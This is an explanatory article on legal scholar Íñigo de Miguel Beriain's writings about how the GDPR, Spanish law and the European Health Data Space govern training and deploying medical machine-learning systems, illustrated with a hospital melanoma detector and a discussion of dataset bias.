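# Íñigo de Miguel Beriain on the GDPR, Data Protection and Machine Learning

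## Who is Íñigo de Miguel Beriain, and what does the GDPR ask of machine learning?

Íñigo de Miguel Beriain is a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU) who writes on bioethics, health law and artificial intelligence. Much of his work on AI concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, and what it allows hospitals, laboratories and companies to do with information about patients. The regulation dates from 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It never mentions machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In medicine those examples are people's scans, blood tests and diagnoses, so someone has to work out how the regulation applies to machine learning.

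### Career and roles

He is a Research Professor of Ikerbasque, the Basque Foundation for Science. According to his Ikerbasque profile, *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain*, he belongs to the research group of the Chair in Law and the Human Genome, in the university's Department of Public Law, and previously did research at Spain's open university (UNED) and at universities in Kraków, Trento and Pisa.

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain's staff page at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU) lists three doctoral theses: on the embryo and biotechnology (UNED, 2003), human dignity beyond anthropocentrism (2014), and the ethical and social impact of new technologies in biomedical practice (2021). Ikerbasque credits him with doctorates in law (2003) and philosophy (2017), but the second date matches none of the three theses. Data protection is one of several subjects he writes about. In *European controls to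 mitigate bias in AI healthcare systems are inadequate* (2025), a press notice about one of his articles, the university credited him with seven books and more than two hundred articles and chapters. His recent titles deal with gene editing and embryo models as well as AI.

His most practical work on the GDPR came out of PANELFIT, a data protection project that the EU funded under Horizon 2020. An author's note at the Dutch bookseller Donner describes him as its co-leader. The project produced guidelines for people who do research and development with information technology, and the part on AI is titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to its footnotes, de Miguel Beriain wrote all of that document except two sections of the part on requirements for developers and innovators. Felix Schaber wrote section 2, on technical robustness and safety, and Gianclaudio Malgieri and Andrés Chomczyk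 Penedo wrote section 7, which corresponds to accountability.

He also sits on Spain's national Bioethics Committee, which reports on the ethical and social side of biomedicine. He is on the scientific committee of the *Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología* (2026), a journal that the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, launched in April 2026. The authority wants the journal to combine academic research, professional practice and its own experience as a regulator, and submissions go through blind peer review. Former directors of the AEPD, the heads of regional authorities and a Supreme Court judge sit on the same committee. This advisory role is a sign of his standing in the field, but it does not mean the authority shares his readings of the GDPR.

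### One hospital, from archive to clinic

Suppose a public hospital has ten years of mole photographs and the matching biopsy results, and wants a program to help its dermatologists identify new moles that might be melanoma. In the training phase, the hospital runs this archive through a learning algorithm until the model's predictions match the biopsy results well enough. In the deployment phase, the finished model receives a photograph of a mole from a patient in the consulting room and returns the probability that it is melanoma.

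The GDPR regulates "processing", which covers almost any operation on personal data, so it applies to both phases and has no separate chapters for them. But the phases have different purposes, affect different people and carry different risks for them, so the hospital has to do its legal analysis twice.

If the hospital replaces names with codes but keeps the key that links them, the data are pseudonymised, and in the hospital's hands they remain personal data. Only anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person, fall outside the regulation. The hospital is also the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, and most of the duties fall on controllers. De Miguel Beriain stresses that developers become controllers as soon as they start processing personal data, well before they have a product.

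**A legal basis (Article 6).** The hospital needs at least one of six grounds: the patient's consent, a contract with the patient, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the controller's legitimate interests, unless the patient's interests outweigh them. Public authorities cannot use the last ground for their official tasks. A public hospital will therefore probably rely on the public interest ground, and Article 6(3) requires the task to have a basis in EU or national law.

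**An exception for health data (Article 9).** Besides a legal basis, processing health or genetic data requires one of the exceptions listed in Article 9, which otherwise forbids processing these special categories of data. Training could rely on explicit consent or on the exception for scientific research that has a basis in law. Deployment fits more naturally under the exception for medical diagnosis and care by professionals under a duty of secrecy. Member states may add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so the rules can differ between countries such as Spain and Germany.

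Article 9 also covers more than medical records. De Miguel Beriain argues that a project that can infer special categories of data has the same obligations as one that starts with them. As an example, he cites a 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues, who used the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict private traits. Their model correctly distinguished between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases. By the same logic, a hospital that predicted illness from missed appointments and postcodes would be handling health data.

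**Purpose limitation and minimisation (Article 5).** Patients let the hospital photograph their moles so that a doctor could treat them. Training a model is a secondary use, and Article 5(1)(b) forbids later uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. Scientific research counts as compatible if the hospital applies the safeguards of Article 89. Lawyers disagree about how much product development counts as research, and about whether the hospital should ask for consent anyway. De Miguel Beriain advises defining the purpose at the start of training or deployment and reviewing it if the system produces unexpected results. He thinks the danger is greatest when a controller runs several operations together and loses sight of their separate purposes.

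Under Article 5(1)(c), the data must also be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The photograph and the biopsy result clearly meet this test, and the patient's age and skin type probably do too. The home address and the psychiatric history do not, unless the hospital can explain how they help to recognise a melanoma. It is harder to say how this rule fits with the large and varied datasets that developers often want in order to reduce bias.

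**Design (Article 25).** Data protection by design obliges the hospital to build in safeguards when it chooses its methods and to keep them working during the processing. For example, it could remove identifiers before any image leaves the clinical system and give the engineers access only to the data they need. In his section of the PANELFIT guidance, Schaber adds that patients can demand the correction of inaccurate data, so developers should plan for retraining that removes data as well as adding them. This costs little to arrange at the start but can be very expensive to add later.

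**Impact assessment (Article 35).** If processing is likely to create a high risk for people's rights, the controller must assess that risk before the processing begins. The regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example, so a ten-year archive almost certainly needs an assessment. The controller decides whether one is required, with advice from its data protection officer, but in practice others also weigh in. The Comité de Bioética de España (2025), the Bioethics Committee on which de Miguel Beriain sits, reports that research ethics committees and data protection officers have sometimes reached contradictory conclusions about whether a project needed an assessment.

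**Research safeguards (Article 89).** If the hospital relies on the rules for research, it must have technical and organisational measures, in particular to ensure data minimisation, and it must use data that no longer identify anyone if the research can be done that way. National law may restrict some patients' rights, such as the right to object, where exercising them would seriously impair the research. According to the Comité de Bioética de España, Spanish law requires the research team in health research on pseudonymised data to be technically and functionally separate from the people who hold the key. The researchers must also undertake not to re-identify anyone, and an ethics committee must report on the project beforehand.

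Once the hospital installs the trained model, the archive matters less, but Schaber warns that under certain circumstances an attacker can learn something about the original data from the model alone, so access to the model needs guarding too. The main concern is now the patient being treated. The hospital needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to use that patient's photograph in care, and it must tell the patient what it does with the data. If it also keeps the photograph to improve the next version of the model, it is using the data for training, and the questions about secondary use apply again.

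**Automated decisions (Article 22).** Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, so whether it applies depends partly on how the hospital uses the model's output. If a dermatologist looks at the mole, considers the probability and makes up her own mind, she has made the decision. If the software refuses a referral and nobody examines the case, the hospital may have made a solely automated decision. The article permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If they use health data, the only permitted grounds are explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and the hospital must also have suitable safeguards in place.

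Most real uses lie between the two, as when a doctor is present but has only four minutes and tends to agree with the system. How much human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 is disputed. De Miguel Beriain, drawing on the British data protection authority, recommends that controllers plan for meaningful review from the design phase. They should build an interface that reviewers can understand, train the reviewers, and give them the authority to override the system. He also wants a record of each decision that shows whether the person asked for human intervention or contested the result, and whether anything changed.

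### The writings and how much weight they carry

The PANELFIT guidance approaches these duties through ethics. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up in 2018, published seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Another EU project, SHERPA, had already analysed the ethical issues at length, so De Miguel Beriain and colleagues looked for the overlap between the seven requirements and the GDPR instead of repeating that analysis.

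Each requirement gets a section, which opens with the Expert Group's wording and the ethical principles behind it, then turns to the corresponding GDPR provisions and ends with a checklist for controllers. The section on human agency and oversight covers the right to human intervention, the limits on automated decisions and the duty to inform people about the logic involved. The section on privacy and data governance covers the principles of purpose limitation, lawfulness, minimisation and fairness. This is useful to developers because it links a phrase like "human oversight" to rules a regulator can enforce. However, the GDPR covers some requirements better than others. It has detailed rules on privacy but none on the energy a model consumes, which is part of the Expert Group's sixth requirement.

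The AI guidance is not binding, and its authors state that it reflects only their own view, although a senior adviser at the Croatian data protection authority reviewed it. It also mixes law with good practice. De Miguel Beriain describes an impact assessment as compulsory for certain kinds of profiling, while the checklist in the same section, which cites the British authority, lists such assessments under best practice. There are also slips, such as Schaber's footnote on the right to contest an automated decision, which cites Article 33(3), on data breaches, instead of Article 22(3). The authors consulted many of their sources in the spring of 2020, before the EU had its AI Act or the European Health Data Space, the new system for reusing health data. The guidance is a good account of how to comply, but readers need the regulation itself to establish what it requires.

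His other texts differ in their authority and in how much they reveal about his own views. Studies for the European Parliament, such as one he co-wrote in 2022, inform legislators but do not bind them or state the Parliament's position. His journal articles, usually co-written, are the best evidence of what he thinks, and their authority depends only on their reasoning. One example is the 2025 article in *Bioethics* with Guillermo Lazcoz, of the Carlos III Health Institute, on European policies against bias in medical AI. The Bioethics Committee's reports have more institutional authority but are weaker evidence of his views. The committee approved its report on the European Health Data Space in plenary on 1 April 2025. The title page lists twelve members and a secretary, and the report does not show who drafted which passage or who compromised on what.

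### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR, which all these texts interpret, may itself change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR along with EU rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission presents it as simplification, but trade unions, consumer organisations and many civil society groups have attacked it as a retreat on fundamental rights. It becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, agree on one text. The governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against that position, and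 that the Parliament was expected to settle its own in February 2027, after which negotiations between the institutions can start. As of December 2026, the proposal has not changed the GDPR. The similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI is a separate law that amends the AI Act and that, according to MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker*, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

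## On what legal grounds may health and genetic data be used for research and AI training?

A hospital that wants to train a model on ten years of mole photographs needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. Consent is an option under both articles, but De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors expect most reuse of health data for research to rely on the public interest rather than consent. They also argue that even a patient's valid consent does not settle whether genetic data may be used, because the same data describe the patient's relatives.

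### Consent to a study and consent to data processing

A patient who joins a study usually signs a form agreeing to take part, for example to have a mole photographed every three months. Consent under the GDPR is separate. It covers the processing of her personal data and is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. PANELFIT's *Issues and gaps analysis on informed consent* (2020) points out that a patient can withdraw either consent without withdrawing the other. She may stay in the study but refuse to let the hospital analyse her data, so a hospital that puts both on a single form has to record which consents each patient gave.

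A hospital can therefore ask patients whether they want to take part and still rely on a legal basis other than consent to process their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle data, suggested in 2020 that consent to take part could then serve as an extra safeguard, but left the conditions unclear.

The PANELFIT analysis lists no individual authors. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel was responsible for it, and the University of the Basque Country was one of several partners, so the analysis's advice cannot be attributed to de Miguel Beriain himself.

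### When consent fits, and how far it reaches

The GDPR does not rank its six legal bases. Consent suits projects in which people can refuse without losing anything and researchers can stop using the data of anyone who later withdraws consent. A patient being treated at a public hospital may not feel free to refuse, and the regulation includes a warning about relying on consent where there is such an imbalance of power. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that consent would be the wrong basis for most clinical trials.

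A patient may withdraw her consent after a hospital has added her photographs to the training set. According to PANELFIT, the Spanish and Irish authorities let a controller continue if it has another legal basis. But the EDPB says that controllers cannot switch bases once processing has begun, and its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, called it "fundamentally unfair" to ask for consent while actually relying on another basis. PANELFIT cautiously concludes that researchers should stop, unless they told people about the other basis in good time and an authority has accepted this way of continuing. The hospital therefore has to choose its legal basis before training starts.

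Researchers often cannot say in advance what they will do with a dataset. Recital 33 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory preamble, therefore lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research follows recognised ethical standards. On this view, a patient could agree to research on skin cancer without knowing every future project. The Working Party held that the recital does not remove the requirement of specific consent, so she could not agree to the use of her photographs for just any research. It wanted the recital read even more strictly for health and genetic data.

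This is awkward for AI developers, who often find new uses for old datasets. PANELFIT recommends giving people a research plan before they consent, updating them as the purpose becomes clearer, and keeping a way to contact them. For a purpose outside the original plan, it recommends that researchers seek new consent before turning to another legal basis. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors show a weaker preference for consent in their later work on health data.

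### Public interest and the research exception

For a public hospital, the main alternative to consent is a task in the public interest, while a private laboratory can also rely on its legitimate interests. If a public and a private university ran the same study with the same safeguards, a participant could object to the private university's use of her data but not to the public one's, because Article 21(6) removes the right to object where research is necessary for a task in the public interest. PANELFIT found this difference hard to justify. One of its proposed remedies was for the EDPB to declare that all research bodies must use either consent or the public interest.

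The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) applies only if EU or national law supports the processing and protects the people concerned. In 2020 many member states had no such law, so their researchers had to rely on explicit consent instead, even where the imbalance of power between doctor and patient made that consent doubtful.

The GDPR does not define research. Under Recital 159, the term should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, which would cover a start-up building a melanoma detector. The European Data Protection Supervisor preferred a narrower test that the start-up might fail, under which research aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing and does not mainly serve private interests.

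In the PANELFIT guidance on AI, de Miguel Beriain and colleagues add that the use of sensitive data must be proportionate to the aim of the research. In his own section, de Miguel Beriain also says that if the hospital discovered that its photographs revealed an immune disorder, it would have to check that this new use was compatible with the original purpose, find a legal ground for using the inferred health data and tell the patients.

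Consent is only one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), but some writers still put it at the centre. *Why Should a Genome Be Protected* mentions the ten exceptions, yet also says that a person's genetic data "may only be processed with their consent" and that each new purpose needs a separate consent, which is too strong as a statement of EU law. *Appropriate Safeguards and Article 89 of the GDPR* is more favourable to research. It starts from Recital 4, under which the right to data protection has to be balanced against other fundamental rights, including, in genetic research, the freedom of the sciences. The wording of the regulation favours this second reading, but only where a legislature has passed the law that Article 9(2)(j) requires.

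### The Spanish rule

Spain has passed one. Additional provision 17 of Organic Law 3/2018, the Spanish data protection act, declares it lawful to use pseudonymised personal data for health research. Our hospital could train its model on the archive without asking ten years of patients for consent, provided that it denies the researchers access to the key, obtains an ethics committee's report and meets the other conditions described earlier.

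If the institution has no ethics committee, the data protection officer or another qualified expert writes the report. The law also lets the holders of the key re-identify patients when there is a real and concrete danger to someone's health or safety, a serious threat to their rights, or a need to give them proper care. For example, if the researchers noticed a melanoma that the original doctor had missed, the hospital could find the patient and call her in.

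The Comité de Bioética de España reads the provision as the national law that Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires when a researcher relies on the public interest. The provision covers only research. A medical school that wanted the same photographs for teaching would need another legal ground, and no research ethics committee would have to examine its request. A hospital in another member state would have to check its own national law. PANELFIT raises the concern that research consortia may place their lead partner wherever the rules are loosest.

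### Whose genetic data?

All of this assumes that each record belongs to one patient. De Miguel Beriain and Jove (2021), in *Is it possible to place limits on the self-determination*, reject that assumption for genetic data. They begin with a family dinner where somebody says they plan to post the results of a home DNA test on Facebook. First cousins share about 12.5% of their DNA, and parents, children and siblings share more, so posting the results would reveal something about everyone at the table.

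They base their argument on the GDPR's definition of personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that the same information can relate to several people. De Miguel Beriain and Jove conclude that a genetic result is the personal data of both the donor and the relatives it gives information about. The relatives therefore have rights under the GDPR, and the donor's wishes are one interest among several. The controller has to weigh those interests first, and any remaining dispute goes to the data protection authority and then to the courts.

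In one of their examples, an aunt pays a company for a DNA test and keeps the results to herself. Her nephew uses the right of access to ask the company for the part that concerns him. In his favour, people need access to their data to exercise other rights, such as the right to correct it. His aunt's private life, any promise of confidentiality, the company's business and the rules on professional secrecy count against him. De Miguel Beriain and Jove think he would probably lose if he were merely curious, but that a medical reason could change the result. They cite a 1999 decision in which the Italian data protection authority gave a woman access to genetic information about a dead relative who had expressly opposed it, because her right to health weighed more.

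If the aunt posts her results online and the nephew wants them taken down, the authors think he would very likely win, because publication exposes him to discrimination and removes the extra protection that Article 9 gives to genetic data. The aunt has a right to control her data here too, but unlike in the first case, that right would very likely not be enough for her to win.

The best textual argument against De Miguel Beriain and Jove is Article 4(13) of the GDPR, which describes genetic data as resulting "in particular" from a sample taken from the person in question. They answer that "in particular" introduces an example and does not exclude other sources. They describe identical twins, one of whom has died, and write that it would be absurd to say that a result from the dead twin's sample reveals nothing about the living one.

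De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors argue that hospitals would not have to write to every patient's family before doing research, because Article 14(5)(d) lifts the duty to inform people where professional secrecy applies, which covers both medical care and biomedical research. In those settings, if consent is the legal basis, the donor's consent is enough. Elsewhere, relatives have full rights as data subjects. Spain's 2007 biomedical research act already requires written consent from everyone concerned before genetic data that could reveal information about relatives go to third parties outside care and research. A hospital therefore takes much less legal risk by training its own model as a research project than by selling genomes to an insurer.

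The argument is weaker on what a controller must do when secrecy does not apply. De Miguel Beriain and Jove think the controller should at least inform relatives to the third or fourth degree, and that this "does not seem to be a disproportionate effort". The fourth degree includes first cousins, so a testing company with a million customers could have to trace many millions of people who never dealt with it, and collect a good deal of new personal data to do so.

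Kuru and de Miguel Beriain (2022), in *Your genetic data is my genetic data*, are more cautious. They examine both possibilities, that relatives are data subjects and that they are not, and conclude that the GDPR can cover relatives, but that this reading creates difficulties when relatives exercise their rights to information, access, erasure and restriction of processing. In the example of the aunt and nephew, telling the nephew that the company holds data about him reveals that his aunt took a test, and giving him access may reveal her results. If he could have the data erased, she would lose results she paid for. If he obtained a restriction, the company could do little more than store the data while the dispute lasted.

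Kuru and de Miguel Beriain therefore ask the EDPB to revisit the *Working Document on Genetic Data*, which the Article 29 Working Party adopted in 2004, and to set principles for such conflicts. In that document, the Working Party suggested that the "biological group" had emerged as a new, legally relevant social group, but it left disputes to be decided case by case. A year before the article with Kuru, de Miguel Beriain and Jove had argued that the GDPR needed courage in its application more than reform. The later article shows that applying it courageously would still leave controllers unsure how to resolve such conflicts.

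The main objection is that the GDPR protects individuals and has no procedure for resolving disagreements within a family. Colin Mitchell and Alison Hall of the PHG Foundation, a Cambridge think tank, make this objection in *Familial genomic data and the GDPR* (2021), a brief for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH). They accept that relatives have interests a controller may have to weigh, but consider it unresolved whether relatives are themselves data subjects. Their example is narrower than the family dinner. A clinic treats several relatives who carry the same rare variant, and its records make it reasonably easy to link the variant to each of them.

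This example shows a gap in De Miguel Beriain and Jove's argument. Personal data must relate to an identifiable person, and a laboratory that holds a woman's genome may not know that she has a nephew. Their argument is strong when the controller can identify the relative, or when someone, such as an insurer, uses the data to make decisions about him. It is much weaker for a pseudonymised research database.

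*The right to be forgotten regarding genetic data* argues that deletion is an extreme remedy that is hard to reconcile with the interests of families and researchers. Mitchell and Hall add that deleting one person's data could harm relatives if it held back research that would have improved their care.

The GDPR does not apply to the data of dead people. In *What Can We Do with the Data of Deceased People*, De Miguel Beriain, Duardo Sánchez and Castillo Parrilla describe such data as valuable for biomedical research but hard to use because the law on them is underdeveloped. If relatives count as data subjects, a dead donor's genome may still fall under the GDPR as her children's personal data.

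### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) gives researchers a common route to health data across the EU. In *El uso de datos de salud para investigación biomédica*, De Miguel Beriain (2023) compared the Commission's 2022 proposal with the existing rules on research and recommended improvements. He expected the EHDS to fundamentally change how Europeans handle their health data.

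The Bioethics Committee approved a report on the proposal in November 2023, in reply to questions from the Spanish health ministry. De Miguel Beriain (2024) summarised the report in a set of slides, *Informe del Comité de Bioética de España sobre aspectos del uso secundario*. According to his summary, the committee defended secondary use on ethical grounds rather than on the practical ground that consent protects patients badly. It argued that life in a community is cooperative, and that people should reconcile privacy with knowledge and public health by deliberating together.

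The final regulation appeared in March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use will apply from March 2029. De Miguel Beriain, López de la Peña de Pablo and Loyo-Menoyo (2025), in *El nuevo reglamento europeo relativo al espacio europeo de datos de salud*, explain how it will work. If a company wants to train a melanoma detector on the archive of our hospital, which is the data holder, it applies to a health data access body for a permit. Each member state must designate a public authority for this role. The access body checks that the purpose is on the permitted list, that no prohibition applies and that the company is asking for no more data than it needs. By default the company receives anonymised data. If it shows that anonymised data are not enough for its purpose, it can receive pseudonymised data, but never names.

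The company works on the data inside a secure processing environment, where the access body can monitor what it does and prevent unauthorised downloads. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended, and the data must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. If the company needs only statistics, it can submit a question and receive an anonymised answer without seeing any records.

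The EHDS regulation expressly lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those for medical devices and AI systems, under scientific research. The work must still contribute to public health, health technology assessment, or high standards of care and medical products. The listing removes much of the doubt about whether a commercial developer is doing research, at least within the EHDS.

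Patients do not have to consent, but Article 71 lets them opt out at any time, without giving reasons, and change their minds later. According to the Comité de Bioética de España, an opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, while the GDPR's right to object covers processing that is already under way. A patient who opts out the day after the company gets its permit therefore cannot use Article 71 to withdraw her photographs from that project.

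Member states may also override an opt-out by law. The applicant must be a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation that performs such tasks or acts for a public authority. The purpose must be on a short list, which includes research for important reasons of public interest, and there must be no other timely and effective way to get equivalent data. The committee thinks this last condition may often be met for rare diseases, where each patient's data matters, and less often elsewhere. It wants a body with ethical expertise to examine each case, preferably through cooperation between the access body and a research ethics committee.

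Ethics committees also have a role in ordinary applications. According to de Miguel Beriain's slides, the 2023 report called for people with knowledge of data ethics to assess access requests. It also noted that most algorithms used as medical devices would need approval from a notified body, which checks devices before they go on sale. In its 2025 report, the committee concluded that any research project must have a report from an ethics committee before the access body grants a permit. The committee conceded that ethics committees are overworked and often lack the technical skill to judge pseudonymisation, and suggested leaving such questions to the access bodies. This would save time but requires properly staffed access bodies.

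The committee expects informed consent to gradually stop being an essential condition for using health data in research. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues reach a similar position on legal grounds in their own article. They criticise Germany and Poland for systematically relying on consent, which in their view makes data hard to move and databases hard to harmonise across Europe. They think the main achievement of the EHDS is to supply the specific law that the GDPR requires for sensitive data, which many states never passed properly. They call the opt-out a concession to the individual and doubt that the new system alone will make the data available, because the rules on fees and intellectual property remain vague.

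### Legitimate interest and the Digital Omnibus

A private developer outside the EHDS may prefer to rely on its legitimate interests. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that this can be a legal basis for training AI models. The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB did not examine special categories of data in the opinion. A company with a legitimate interest in detecting melanoma still needs an Article 9 exception for the photographs it uses.

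The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would write this approach into the GDPR. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems, unless another law requires consent or people's rights outweigh those interests. People would gain an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in training sets despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the system's outputs. The exception would help a company that trains a chatbot on web pages, but it would do little for a hospital that collects health data on purpose.

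The hospital would gain more from the proposed definition of scientific research, which requires a contribution to society's knowledge and wellbeing but also allows a commercial aim. The start-up with the melanoma detector could then qualify, even under a test much like the Supervisor's, if it followed the ethical standards of its field.

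## How much personal data should a medical AI system use, and how should it be designed?

Even after the hospital with the mole photographs has a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, data minimisation limits it to the data its purpose requires, which favours a small archive with few details about each patient. Its engineers want more details about more patients from more places, partly because a program trained mostly on images of fair skin may miss melanomas on dark skin. Even to check for this problem, the hospital has to record skin type, which it might otherwise have left out. De Miguel Beriain has written about this conflict both as an adviser to developers and as a critic of EU policy on biased medical AI.

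### Minimisation, stage by stage

In the parts of the PANELFIT guidance on AI that he wrote, de Miguel Beriain interprets "necessary" strictly. A controller must show that it needs the data for its objective and that no realistic, less intrusive method would do. It cannot justify using the data by saying that its chosen method requires them. If anonymous data would not be enough, the hospital should at least try to work with pseudonymised data. He also advises against deep learning where another technique gives the same outcome, because developers find it hard to tell which features a deep learning model needs. Other techniques seldom match deep learning on photographs, so this advice will rarely prevent a melanoma project from using it.

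De Miguel Beriain follows a project through six stages, from planning to deployment, and works through the example of a tool that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. His advice also applies easily to a tool that assesses moles.

In the planning stage, developers decide what the tool is for before they collect any data. A program that supports a radiologist can be less accurate than one that replaces her, and the accuracy required largely determines how much data they need. De Miguel Beriain wants developers to fix acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives at the same stage. He warns that a marginal gain in accuracy sometimes takes significantly more personal data, and asks developers to consider a lower but acceptable level of accuracy, which he leaves them to set. This trade-off is uncomfortable in cancer diagnosis, where losing one percentage point of sensitivity means missing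 one more melanoma in every hundred.

The team should also carry out the impact assessment at this stage, and de Miguel Beriain recommends further assessments at later stages because the risks of AI are hard to foresee. The team should set deletion dates and either train its engineers in data protection or bring in an expert.

The X-ray team should start with the images alone. Age, sex, earlier illnesses, diet, postcode and sporting habits might improve the diagnosis, but the team should add each one only if it raises accuracy enough to justify its use. De Miguel Beriain admits that this is difficult to judge in advance, so he suggests using a learning curve. The team would train the model on a restricted set of data, measure its accuracy, and add data only while the additions seem necessary.

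He illustrates the point with a tool that the Norwegian tax administration built to find errors in tax returns. Its developers tested 500 variables and kept 30. He concludes that they could probably have avoided collecting so many if they had selected better at the start. That conclusion relies partly on hindsight, because the developers learned which 30 mattered by testing all 500. The case is better evidence for deleting the other 470 promptly. Elsewhere he accepts that developers may need large datasets in training to find out whether a tool is useful at all, but he wants a much more detailed justification for using large amounts of data at deployment.

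The learning curve also has a weakness that he does not discuss. Average accuracy levels off once the model has been trained on enough patients from the largest group, even if it has been trained on very few from a smaller one. The hospital would need a separate curve for each group.

**Preparing the data.** Developers often merge datasets, and the merged data can identify people whom neither dataset identified alone. De Miguel Beriain recommends testing for this with methods such as k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its identifying traits with at least k − 1 others. The record of a 34-year-old man from a small village might fail the test until the hospital replaced his age with a ten-year band and his village with a province. Developers should also check for bias before training. If their patients are mainly white and over forty, they must tell users that the tool may work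 less well for others.

During training, the team removes any data the model does not need. It can also use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting updates, or differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one patient's contribution. De Miguel Beriain takes these measures from a list by the Spanish data protection authority and does not discuss their drawbacks. The noise in differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, so it can protect the privacy of patients with dark skin but also make the tool less accurate for them.

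To validate the tool, developers should test it under the conditions in which doctors will use it. If they intend it for Italy, they should use data from Italian patients or a similar population, and test again if the patients change. They should then delete the training data unless they have a lawful need to keep them, for instance to refine the system. De Miguel Beriain concedes that they will probably need the old data again if they find a mistake. Since almost any medical model will need correcting, developers could use this exception to keep the data indefinitely unless the hospital sets a firm date for deletion.

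**Deployment.** Some models, such as support vector machines, contain personal data because they store some of their training examples and use them to make predictions. Before passing such a model to another hospital, the developer must delete the data or show that deletion would degrade the model. If the data stay in, the developer also needs a legal basis for sharing them and must inform the patients.

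### The 2022 study on datasets

De Miguel Beriain returned to bias in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022). He wrote it with Pilar Nicolás Jiménez, María José Rementería, Davide Cirillo, Atia Cortés, Diego Saby and Guillermo Lazcoz. The team from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Rementería, Cirillo, Cortés and Saby) prepared the technical part, which divides bias by when it arises:

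- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the developers. Doctors who learned to recognise melanoma from pictures of fair skin would bring it into the archive.
- Technical bias enters while developers build the system. The team cites a breast cancer model whose developers used 60,000 mammograms, 95% of them from white women.
- Emerging bias appears later, when the users or the data no longer match the intended use. A mole detector built for dermatologists could develop it in a general practice.

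The team also sets out three mathematical criteria for fairness, not all of which suit medicine. "Independence" requires the program to flag the same share of patients in each group, which makes no sense if melanoma is more common in one of them. "Separation" compares patients with the same true diagnosis, so the program should detect the same share of real melanomas on dark skin as on light. "Sufficiency" requires a given risk score to mean the same thing in every group.

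The summary lists five policy options, though it gives their number as four. The EU could fix the mismatches between existing laws rather than pass a new one on bias, prevent bias from the earliest stages of development, certify datasets, give people rights to information about the data behind decisions that affect them, or help companies comply, for example by giving them access to good public databases. The case for certification usefully distinguishes datasets from AI tools. A dataset can be judged fair only for a known purpose. Data from women alone, for example, suit a tool for cervical cancer but not one that allocates hospital beds. A dataset's certificate should therefore describe its contents, while an AI tool's certificate should refer to a particular use.

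The study's boldest claim is that AI will probably, at some point, make less biased recommendations than people do, because its flaws can be reviewed and corrected consistently. The study gives evidence on both sides. After researchers showed that commercial programs misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women especially often, IBM substantially improved its system. Amazon, however, abandoned a recruitment tool after failing to remove its bias against women. De Miguel Beriain had written in the PANELFIT guidance that there were good reasons to doubt whether an auditor could check how a machine learning system works. An auditor can still measure the system's errors group by group, which is much harder to do with thousands of individual doctors. The claim is plausible if someone takes those measurements.

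### "Is more data always better?"

*Is more data always better?* (2025), by Guillermo Lazcoz and de Miguel Beriain in *Bioethics*, is centrally concerned with who does the measuring and when. They argue that European medical device rules may prove inadequate against bias, which they regard as a social problem as well as a technical one. In UPV/EHU's press notice, de Miguel Beriain explains that the rules suit traditional biomedical research, "in which everything is relatively stable", whereas complex AI systems change over time. A check before sale may therefore be a poor guide to the system that doctors are using two years later.

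De Miguel Beriain calls simply adding more data "reductionist" because it treats bias as a matter of code and datasets alone. Adding data also exposes more sensitive information. He gives the example of a system that works badly on darker skin because it was trained on a population with mostly very fair skin. Some illustrative numbers show how much adding data would help.

Suppose the hospital tests its program on 1,000 melanomas from patients with light skin and 30 from patients with dark skin. The program detects 900 and 27 of them, a sensitivity of 90% in both groups. The usual 95% margin of error is

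1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured sensitivity and n the number of melanomas. For light skin the margin is about 2 percentage points, and for dark skin about 11. The formula is rough for so few cases, and a better one, the Wilson interval, puts the sensitivity for dark skin between 74% and 97%. The hospital cannot conclude that the program works equally well for both groups.

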